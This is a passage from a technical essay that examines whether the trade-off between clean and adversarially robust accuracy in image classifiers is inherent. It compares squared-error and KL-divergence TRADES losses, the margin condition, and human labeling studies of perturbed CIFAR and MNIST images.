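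The learning rates also differed, at 0.1 for KL and 0.05 for squared error. Pang and colleagues chose them from a preliminary comparison, described below, in which halving the KL rate raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5. Using 0.05 for both losses would therefore probably have made squared error look better.

The PGD attack used to choose the final version of each network also differed, because it had the same loss as that network's training. This treats the two losses alike, but nobody has measured the effect of this choice.

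An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.61% clean accuracy in Ganz and colleagues' experiments. TRADES with KL divergence scored about 12 points lower, and replacing the KL divergence with squared error recovered 2 of those points.

### Which measures of distance work

The preliminary comparison covered eight losses at three learning rates, all with the Mądry method and a ResNet-18. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. The attack was 10-step PGD, so robust accuracy is higher than it would be under AutoAttack.

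| Loss | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 75.91 / 52.16 | 77.98 / 52.74 | 78.45 / 51.13 |
| ℓ1 distance | 58.51 / 43.87 | 64.88 / 46.77 | 70.02 / 47.76 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 58.34 / 43.71 | 59.75 / 45.02 | 65.65 / 46.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 53.06 / 40.08 | 55.27 / 41.86 | 68.50 / 46.49 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 79.41 / 51.75 | 81.27 / 51.85 | 80.12 / 49.10 |
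| Squared ℓ1 distance | 79.87 / 50.96 | 81.49 / 52.00 | 81.26 / 47.51 |
| KL divergence | 82.74 / 53.02 | 83.21 / 51.52 | 82.65 / 47.45 |
| Squared error | 80.59 / 54.63 | 83.38 / 54.01 | 81.43 / 51.13 |

The four plain distances give much lower clean accuracy than KL divergence or squared error. Three of them were still improving on both measures at 0.01, the lowest rate in the comparison, so poor tuning may explain part of their failure.

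The theorems aren't specific to squared error, so they can't explain this ranking. Theorem 2 also covers the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared ℓ1 distance, but neither beats KL divergence. The advantage seems to be specific to squared Euclidean distance.

One possible reason is that when the target is a single recorded label, squared error adds a penalty for having one strong rival label, which is what an attacker needs to change the answer. Every loss in the table except the two Euclidean ones then depends only on p, the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. For example, KL divergence is −ln p and the ℓ1 distance is 2(1 − p). Squared error also depends on how the network distributes the remaining probability. If p is 0.6 and the other 0.4 all goes to one wrong label, the squared error is 0.32, but if the 0.4 is spread evenly over nine labels, it is 0.18. KL divergence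 is 0.51 in both cases. Consistent with this explanation, Euclidean distance has the highest robust accuracy of the four plain distances, and squared error has the highest of the other four losses.

Pang and colleagues note that, unlike the plain distances, KL divergence may have gradients that concentrate on images the network has not yet learned. Squared error is closer to the plain distances. With two labels, the gradient with respect to the difference between the network's raw outputs has size 1 − p for KL divergence and 4p(1 − p)² for squared error. Both are 0.5 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.04, so squared error gives almost no weight to images that the network gets badly wrong. If some copied labels are wrong, as Dong and colleagues argue, this could help. But the squared ℓ1 distance has the same property and doesn't beat KL divergence, so the rival-label explanation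 fits the table better. Neither explanation concerns whether the target should change with x′.

### The check for gradient masking

A new loss can also raise measured robustness by producing a network whose gradients mislead the attack. To check for this gradient masking, Pang and colleagues attacked their larger WideResNet-28-10 networks with 40-step PGD from five starting points and raised the perturbation limit from 0 to 255/255. At 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other. Unless a classifier gives every image the same label, its true robust accuracy at that limit is zero, and any higher measurement means the attack is failing. The measured accuracy fell to zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

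A network could pass this check and still defeat PGD at 8/255, where the attacker is limited to much smaller perturbations. AutoAttack gives some additional protection against this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. For ResNet-18 with the Mądry loss, robust accuracy falls from 53.02% under 10-step PGD to 48.39% under AutoAttack for KL divergence, and from 54.01% to 49.41% for squared error. Both drops are 4.6 points, whereas masking under squared error should have made its drop larger. This comparison is rough because the PGD and AutoAttack figures come from separate experiments, so small differences would not mean much.

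### A million generated images

Pang and colleagues got their leaderboard results using larger networks and a million additional images generated by DDPM, a diffusion model trained only on the original training set. The baseline is a recipe by Rebuffi and colleagues that uses TRADES with KL divergence. Each entry again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Test | Network | KL baseline | Squared error, β = 3 | Squared error, β = 4 |
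|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.61 / 61.04 | 88.10 / 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 89.01 / 63.35 | 88.57 / 63.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.24 / 77.37 | 91.52 / 77.89 | 90.83 / 78.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 63.66 / 31.08 | 62.08 / 31.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 65.56 / 33.05 | 63.99 / 33.65 |

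With β = 4, squared error is better on both measures in every row. With β = 3, the clean gains are larger, from 1.3 to 5.1 points, but robust accuracy falls slightly for the two WideResNet-70-16 networks.

β is the main confound, because lowering it raises clean accuracy whatever the loss. Pang and colleagues varied β with squared error. A year later, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, did the same with KL divergence, using a million images from EDM, a better diffusion model. Both groups trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

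| β | Squared error, DDPM images | KL divergence, EDM images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64 / 60.78 | 90.77 / 63.23 |
| 5 | 87.19 / 61.05 | 91.12 / 63.35 |
| 4 | 87.89 / 61.11 | 91.30 / 63.11 |
| 3 | 88.60 / 60.89 | 91.83 / 63.03 |
| 2 | 89.28 / 60.13 | 92.46 / 62.32 |

Lowering β from 6 to 2 raises clean accuracy by 2.6 points with squared error and 1.7 with KL divergence, while robust accuracy falls by less than a point in both cases. Gaining clean accuracy at low β with little loss of robust accuracy therefore does not require squared error. Pang and colleagues associate this gain with large networks and generated data.

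They don't report the baseline's β. Wang and colleagues, who built on the same implementation, used 5. If the baseline did too, changing the loss raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, from 85.97% to 87.19%, and lowering β to 3 added another 1.4, so changing the loss accounts for a little under half of the 2.6-point gain. If the baseline used 6, changing the loss accounts for only a quarter.

The split also depends on which change comes first. In the KL column, lowering β from 5 to 3 adds only 0.7 points. If that also held for the baseline, the loss would explain almost three quarters of the gain. But the networks trained on EDM images already had high clean accuracy and less room to improve, so lowering β would probably add more than 0.7 points to the baseline. A reasonable guess is that the loss explains about half of the gain, with a wide margin of error.

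Two other differences probably worked against squared error. The baseline trained for 800 passes with batches of 1,024 images, while the squared-error networks trained for 400 passes with batches of 512. In Wang and colleagues' KL experiments, the longer schedule with larger batches added 0.3 points of clean and 0.6 points of robust accuracy. The usual KL recipe, unlike the squared-error one, also includes label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the recorded label and spreads it over the labels. Smoothing added 0.7 points of clean and 0.5 points of robust accuracy to Wang and colleagues' KL network.

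### How strong the KL baseline was

Pang and colleagues left out CutMix, a technique that pastes part of one training image into another, because its effect seemed to depend on details of the implementation. They used baseline figures without CutMix as well, which is the right way to isolate the loss. But Wang and colleagues list better results for Rebuffi and co-authors' recipe, presumably with CutMix included:

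| Test | Network | Stronger KL baseline | Squared error, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.10 / 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 88.57 / 63.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79 / 78.69 | 90.83 / 78.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41 / 32.06 | 62.08 / 31.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 63.99 / 33.65 |

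Squared error is now better on both measures only in the first row, and it is worse on both in two of the others.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to a direct test without CutMix. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with KL divergence, β = 5, and the same batch size and number of passes as Pang and colleagues' squared-error networks. The million training images came from an older diffusion model, and only the method of sampling from it varied. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The DDPM images have an FID of 3.28, between two of these sets:

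| Loss | Images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 5 | Older model, improved sampler | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| Squared error, β = 5 | DDPM | 3.28 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| Squared error, β = 4 | DDPM | 3.28 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| KL, β = 5 | Older model, best sampler | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |

KL divergence did about as well as squared error here, even with slightly worse images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because image sets with the same FID can differ in how useful they are for training, and the KL runs also used label smoothing. Still, any benefit from squared error is probably small once a million generated images are available. The result also suggests that 85.97% was a low baseline for KL divergence.

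### The return to KL divergence

Tianyu Pang, lead author of the SCORE paper, is also second author of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which nevertheless uses the standard TRADES objective, with KL divergence in the penalty. The paper does not explain why it uses KL divergence instead of squared error, although it follows the SCORE paper in leaving out CutMix.

Wang and colleagues got much larger gains from adding generated training images than anyone had from changing the loss. On CIFAR-10, adding a million EDM-generated images raised their WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 84.55% to 91.13% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 63.35%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

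Robust overfitting also disappeared, although the loss was still KL divergence. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 54.57% to 44.89% after 400 passes. With 20 million generated images, it peaked at 67.31% and was 67.30% after 2,400 passes.

This doesn't fit well with the explanation that overfitting begins when the usual error falls below C. Collecting more images doesn't change C, and in Pang and colleagues' simulation SCORE rose even with plentiful data. The explanation could still be right if the usual error never got as low as C with 20 million images. That is possible, since Wang and colleagues think the network was too small to make full use of so much data.

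### KL divergence as a weighted squared error

In later work on the loss itself, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) showed that KL divergence is equivalent, for training purposes, to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy term. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed this result into a new loss in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*.

In the TRADES penalty, let p be the network's label distribution on the original image and q its distribution on the perturbed one. Let m_jk be the difference between the raw outputs for labels j and k on the original image, and n_jk the same difference on the perturbed image. KL(p‖q) then has the same gradients as

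¼ · Σ p_j · p_k · (m_jk − n_jk)² − Σ p_j · log q_j,

where the first sum is over all pairs of labels and the second over all labels. When taking gradients, we treat n_jk and the probabilities p_j and p_k as constants. The squared term therefore changes only the output on the original image, and the cross-entropy term changes only the output on the perturbed one.

This squared error compares raw outputs, whereas Pang and colleagues' compares probabilities, so the result does not make their loss a special case of KL divergence. It does show how KL divergence weights disagreements. In an example with two labels, the raw outputs on the perturbed image are tied. If the network gives one label a probability of 0.88 on the original image, the raw outputs there differ by 2 and the weight p_j·p_k is 0.105, so the gradient has size 0.21. If the probability is 0.9975, the raw outputs differ by 6, but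 the weight is only 0.0025 and the gradient shrinks to 0.015. KL divergence thus barely changes a confident output on the original image, however much the perturbed output disagrees with it.

Cui and colleagues let the squared term change both outputs and raised the weights to the power 0.4, which increases the weight in the confident example from 0.0025 to about 0.09. They then computed the weights from the average output for each class, because a single image's output may be wrong. They tested each step on CIFAR-100 with an improved version of TRADES and AutoAttack at 8/255:

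| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Equivalent two-term form | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared term changes both outputs | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Weights raised to the power 0.4 | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, as the theorem predicts. The full change adds 2.9 points to clean accuracy and 1.6 to robust accuracy. The coefficient of the squared term works much like β. Reducing it from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy to 67.52% and lowered robust accuracy to 31.29%, which is still a point higher than with KL divergence.

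These gains are similar to those Pang and colleagues reported, but Cui and colleagues did not change the definition of robust error. Their loss still penalizes differences between the outputs at x and x′. A better-behaved loss can evidently reduce the measured trade-off while still encouraging local invariance, which makes it harder to attribute the success of squared error to SCORE.

The advantage was smaller when Cui and colleagues replaced only the KL loss in Wang and colleagues' recipe. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 72.58% to 73.65% and robust accuracy from 38.83% to 39.37%. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%.

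## Whether the true label can change within the perturbation set

Three years before SCORE, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, also attributed the trade-off to the definition of robust error. They proved that whether the definition matters depends on whether an attacker can change an image's most likely label without leaving the perturbation set.

### Errors relative to a reference classifier

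Suggala and colleagues compare a classifier f with a reference classifier g, which for photographs would be human vision. Replacing x with some x′ in B(x) counts as an adversarial attack on f only if three things hold:

- f(x) = g(x), so f is right about the original input.
- g(x′) = g(x), so the change leaves the reference label alone.
- f(x′) ≠ g(x′), so f is wrong about the perturbed input.

The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such an x′ exists. If f misclassifies x itself, the mistake counts only as clean error. The training objective is the clean error plus λ times the adversarial risk, where λ sets the weight on robustness.

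This definition is more lenient than the perturbed-point definition. In the earlier two-bit example, the classifier that always outputs 0 has a perturbed-point error of 75%. Here its adversarial risk is zero because its output never changes, so only its clean error of 25% is counted. For graphs, Gosch and colleagues later introduced the notion of over-robustness, which describes classifiers whose output stays the same even when the true label changes.

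Theorem 1 shows that if the reference classifier g is Bayes-optimal, any classifier that minimizes the objective is also Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of λ. The proof, like the later one by Gosch and colleagues for graphs, shows that a Bayes-optimal classifier that agrees with g minimizes both parts of the objective. The result also holds when the logistic loss (the two-label form of cross-entropy) replaces the count of errors, as long as the label probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from 50%.

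The stipulation objection to SCORE also applies here, because the theorem measures robustness against the same classifier that defines accuracy. Suggala and colleagues note that the trade-off returns if the reference classifier is not Bayes-optimal. Minimizing the clean error then favors the most likely labels, while minimizing the adversarial risk favors agreement with the reference, and λ sets their relative weight. Suggala and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal reference reasonable for images because people supply both the labels and the standard of robustness.

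### The margin condition

Their results about the usual definition are more informative. Theorem 2 drops the requirement that g(x′) = g(x), and Theorem 3 also replaces the reference label with the recorded label y. With λ = 1, the objective in Theorem 3 is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues. Both theorems assume the margin condition, under which the most likely label is constant within B(x) for almost every x. Given that assumption, every minimizer is again Bayes-optimal, whether the loss is the count of errors or the logistic loss.

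So the loss that Pang and colleagues criticize doesn't reduce clean accuracy in the ideal case. It can still distort the probabilities, as when it turned 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.75 at both inputs, but the predicted labels stay correct.

Theorem 4 shows that if no Bayes-optimal rule satisfies the margin condition, then for every λ above some threshold the minimizers are not Bayes-optimal. Suggala and colleagues prove this by comparing a Bayes-optimal classifier with one that always gives the same answer. Let p be the share of inputs from which the attacker can reach a point with a different most likely label (the smallest such share, if there are several Bayes-optimal rules). On each of these inputs, a Bayes-optimal classifier is right at least half the time before the attack and always wrong after it, so its objective is at least λp/2. An attack can't change the constant classifier's answer, so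 its objective is at most 1. When λ exceeds 2/p, the constant classifier therefore has a lower objective than any Bayes-optimal one.

If the margin condition fails for 10% of inputs (p = 0.1), this argument only applies for λ above 2/p = 20, whereas the usual adversarial training objective has λ = 1. The true threshold may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that every violation of the condition reduces clean accuracy in practice.

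Suggala and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a simulation. The inputs are spread evenly over two squares in a plane, with sides of length 2 and a gap of 2 between them. A point has label 1 with probability 0.7 in the right square and 0.3 in the left. The best rule predicts the more likely label in each square and is wrong 30% of the time. They drew 100,000 points and trained linear classifiers with different perturbation limits. The clean error stayed at 30% for limits up to 1, which is half the width of the gap. Beyond 1, it rose when λ was large but not when λ was small.

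Because the label probabilities in this simulation are constant within each square, only the theorem covers the case that worries Pang and colleagues, in which the probabilities change but the most likely label doesn't.

### Why ordinary training is not enough

Suggala and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary training isn't sufficient even if the Bayes-optimal classifier is also the most robust one. They support each reason with a theorem about data drawn from two overlapping Gaussian distributions.

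The available classifiers may not include the optimal one. For example, among linear classifiers that use only half of the coordinates, the one with the lowest clean error is within 10 percentage points of the optimal error, but an attacker can fool it on more than 95% of inputs with tiny perturbations.

A nearly optimal classifier can also be far from robust. Suppose 3,000 of the input values are irrelevant, and the classifier gives each a weight of 1/√3000, or about 0.018. On ordinary inputs, their contributions to the classifier's score mostly cancel out, and the clean error is within 2 points of the optimum. But an attacker who moves each of these values by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the score by 3,000 × 0.018 × 0.03, or about 1.6, which can be enough to change the answer.

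The remaining reason applies even with unlimited data. If the data occupy only a few of the available dimensions, as natural images seem to, the weights on the other dimensions don't affect clean accuracy, so ordinary training by gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible on natural inputs but vulnerable to attack on more than 95% of them. Many classifiers are Bayes-optimal in this case, and adversarial training is a way to choose a robust one.

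### A dilemma for the artifact claim

These theorems make it hard to attribute the trade-off to the definition of robust error. Suppose first that the margin condition holds. The Bayes-optimal classifier, suitably extended to inputs that never occur, then minimizes both standard error and robust error as usually defined, so there is no conflict for a new definition to remove. The trade-off in real networks would then have to come from limited data, limited network capacity, or a training loss that works badly with either.

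If the margin condition fails, the definitions give different results, and the usual one can create a trade-off. Suppose inputs a and b are equally likely, an attacker can turn each into the other, and the probability of label 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.4 at b. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 1 at a and 0 at b, so it is right 90% of the time at a and 60% at b, for a clean accuracy of 75%. But its original-label robust accuracy is zero, because whatever the recorded label is, the attacker can pick the input where the classifier predicts the other label.

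| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Original-label robust accuracy | Perturbed-point robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Always answers 1 | 65% | 65% | 0% |

The last column treats the most likely label as correct, so it can exceed the clean accuracy. No classifier does better than 65% on original-label robust accuracy, so choosing the most robust classifier by that measure means giving up 10 points of clean accuracy. The constant classifier wins here once λ exceeds 0.13, although the proof of Theorem 4 guarantees this only above 2.

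If the margin condition fails for many images, the AutoAttack benchmark counts some correct answers as errors. That would support the claim that the trade-off is an artifact, but it would also create a problem for Pang and colleagues, who accept the condition and test their networks with AutoAttack.

The condition can fail without causing a trade-off. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the label is certain and changes at 0.5, and the attacker can move an input by 0.1. The correct rule has 100% clean accuracy and 80% original-label robust accuracy, because the attacker can push the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy, because each input between 0.3 and 0.5 can be paired with the input 0.2 above it, which has a different label. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where the classifier can give only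 one answer, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. These pairs make up 40% of the inputs, so at least 20% of all inputs are errors.

Here the definition of robust error limits robust accuracy but does not reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls when one side of the boundary has more data or more certain labels, because the most robust classifier then moves the boundary away from that side to reduce robust errors there.

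### How far apart the classes are

Whether photographs satisfy the margin condition is partly an empirical question. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

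| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to the training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Perturbation limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images, two of which are duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 out of 255 in at least one color value, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

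Yang and colleagues then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against perturbations of up to r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input from one of the classes is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation of up to r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so its own class is still the nearest or tied for nearest. They conclude that the trade-off is "not inherent" and comes from current training methods.

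Their training results fit this conclusion. On its own training images, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore appeared only on new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, improved both measures for TRADES. On SVHN with β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

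However, separation between sampled images is a much weaker condition than the margin condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all images that can occur, while they measured only those in the datasets. They argue that closer pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

I don't think the absence of close pairs tells us much in so many dimensions.

Suppose each image is pure random noise, with 3,072 values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and its correct label depends only on whether the first value is above 0.5. Two such images practically always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one value, so any realistic dataset of them would look well separated. Yet an attacker can change the correct label of about 6% of the images by moving the first value by 8/255.

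The perturbation set also contains images that no camera would ever take, and their true labels have to be defined. If x′ takes the label of the nearest natural image, as in Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's rule, the margin condition holds if the classes are more than 2ε apart. If people decide what x′ shows, that separation doesn't guarantee the condition, because a perturbed photograph of a dog can look like a cat without being close to any photograph of a cat.

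### Digits that change class

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to images of handwritten digits that alter the label people give but not the classifier's prediction. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier is wrong to keep the same prediction. In the more familiar kind, which they call sensitivity-based, the prediction changes even though people would still give the image the same label.

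Their automated attack searches for the training image of another class that is most similar to an MNIST digit after small rotations and shifts, then makes the digit as much like that image as the perturbation limit allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a label other than the original.

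| Attack | Share of digits that changed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between MNIST training digits of different classes is 0.737. That is more than twice 0.3, so their theorem guarantees that a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those digits when changes to the images are limited to 0.3. But people see a different digit in at least a fifth of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that limit. The classifier from the theorem would still give those images their original labels, so a benchmark would count its answers as correct even though they are wrong by human standards.

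Real networks make the same mistake. One network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a perturbation limit of 0.4. On the automated examples at this limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. An undefended network did better than the robust ones on examples whose label had changed, and training against larger perturbations increased the disagreement with human labels.

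Such networks still do well on the MNIST test set because it contains only centered, tidied digits and none of the in-between images. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but within MNIST it is a fairly good one, even under perturbations of 0.4.

A perturbation set could leave out every image with a different label if it were defined by a distance that always agrees with human labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by comparing each input with labeled examples.

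The limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are far larger than those used for photographs, and digits are unusually easy to alter by changing a few strokes. These results show that the margin condition can fail at limits researchers use, but not that it fails for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### People looking at attacked photographs

When Suggala and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 satisfies the margin condition, the best evidence came from *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018). In its ℓ∞ study, 99 people labeled CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 0.1. Their average accuracy was 91% on the original images, 79% on attacked images kept as similar to the originals as possible, and 36% on images designed to mislead people as well as the network. The condition clearly fails at 0.1, but that is about three times the usual limit of 8/255,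 for which Suggala and colleagues left the question open.

Later work suggests that whether a perturbation changes the class people see depends on which network was used to compute it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed images from Restricted ImageNet for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among the nine classes. At an ℓ2 limit of 30, perturbations computed from an ordinary network hardly affected the answers, while those from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When the perturbations from the adversarially trained network targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

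An ℓ2 limit of 30 is large, since changing every value in one of these images by 4/255, the standard ImageNet limit, gives an ℓ2 length of only about 6. So the experiment doesn't show that labels change within the standard perturbation set, only that earlier attacks, which were mostly generated using ordinary networks, were a poor way to look for such changes.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, then examined the 2,629 test images it got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high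 confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. These "deceptive" images, about 280 of them, are the clearest violations of the margin condition, because the attack seems to have produced a recognizable object of another class. The rest were "ambiguous", with no clear object. They fit Pang and colleagues' account better, since the label distribution has evidently changed, though the original label might still be the most likely.

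Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the attacked test set. This assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. On the other 2,629 attacked images, the three people's average accuracy works out to about 64%, roughly 25 points lower than on the unattacked versions. The attack therefore accounts for about 6 or 7 of the 9.5 points that people lose, and the rest come from images that were already hard to label.

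Their scaling laws predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data, and the predicted accuracy also levels off near 90%. This only weakly supports the human figure, because the prediction extrapolates to perfect synthetic data and unlimited computing power.

The sample of three people, all from the research team, is small. However, AutoAttack targets the network. An attack designed to mislead people could probably change the label of more images within the same limit, so 7.3% may well underestimate how often the condition fails.

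Fort (2025) gives similar anecdotal evidence in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. At a lecture, Fort showed an image of a house and one of the sea, both adversarially perturbed by at most 8/255, and gave the audience a short list of possible labels. Like the network, most of the audience saw the house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two selected images aren't enough to estimate how common this is.

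*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people on whether images had been perturbed, at limits from 1/255 to 8/255, but someone can notice a perturbation and still see the same object. None of these studies ran a proper test of the margin condition, which would require a large group of people to label a random sample of photographs attacked at 8/255 with the aim of changing the human label.

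### What the invalid images can explain

If the estimate of 727 invalid images is about right, the definition accounts for 28% of the leading network's errors under attack. Excluding those images would raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors are on images that still show their original class, so they would count as errors under any of the definitions.

That concerns robust accuracy, whereas the trade-off is about clean accuracy. As in the example with evenly spread inputs, label changes near a boundary can limit robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. They are more likely to lower clean accuracy when they occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used in adversarial training also produce invalid images, and the network then learns to give each of them its original label. A picture of a dog that has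 been altered to look like a cat is still labeled a dog, which could make the network more likely to call real cats dogs. The size of this effect is unknown, but one could measure it by removing or relabeling the invalid training images and checking how much clean accuracy the network regains.

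## Theorems that call the trade-off inherent

Several theorems describe data on which no classifier can achieve both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness, even with unlimited training examples. Bunzel cites the best known, by Tsipras and colleagues, as showing that the trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training. In all of these theorems, an error is a prediction that differs from the original input's label. To know whether they count against Pang and colleagues, we have to check whether each still holds when an error is a prediction that differs from the true label at x′.

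### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. One of these weak features carries little information about the label, but the average of many predicts it very accurately. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε.

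Theorem 2.1 states that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 this limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is the theorem's limit for that clean accuracy.

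The attacker in the proof subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Before the attack, x₁ conflicts with the weak features' distribution on 5% of inputs, and on those inputs x₁ is wrong. After the attack, they conflict on 95% of inputs, and on those x₁ is right. The conflicting inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to treat them the same way. With 99% clean accuracy, it can side with x₁ in at most a fifth of the conflicts, because a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack it is then right on a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (Spending its allowed mistakes on other inputs would gain it less.)

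An example with p = 0.95, d = 100, η = 0.3 and ε = 0.6 shows the attack's effect on the true label distribution. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of P(+1) to P(−1), are convenient here because the features' contributions add up. The reliable feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in favor of the label it matches. A weak feature with value xᵢ contributes 2ηxᵢ.

For a typical input of class +1, the weak features average 0.3, so they contribute 100 · 0.6 · 0.3 = 18. If x₁ is +1, the total is about 20.9. The attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.6, which changes their average to −0.3, their contribution to −18, and the total to about −15.1. Among naturally occurring inputs equal to x′, only about 3 in 10 million belong to class +1.

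| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Original-label robust accuracy | Perturbed-point robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Uses x₁ alone | 95% | 95% | 0.6% |

The attacker in the table changes only the weak features. It could also move x₁ from 1 to 0.4 within the limit, but no input has x₁ = 0.4, so the true distribution is undefined there.

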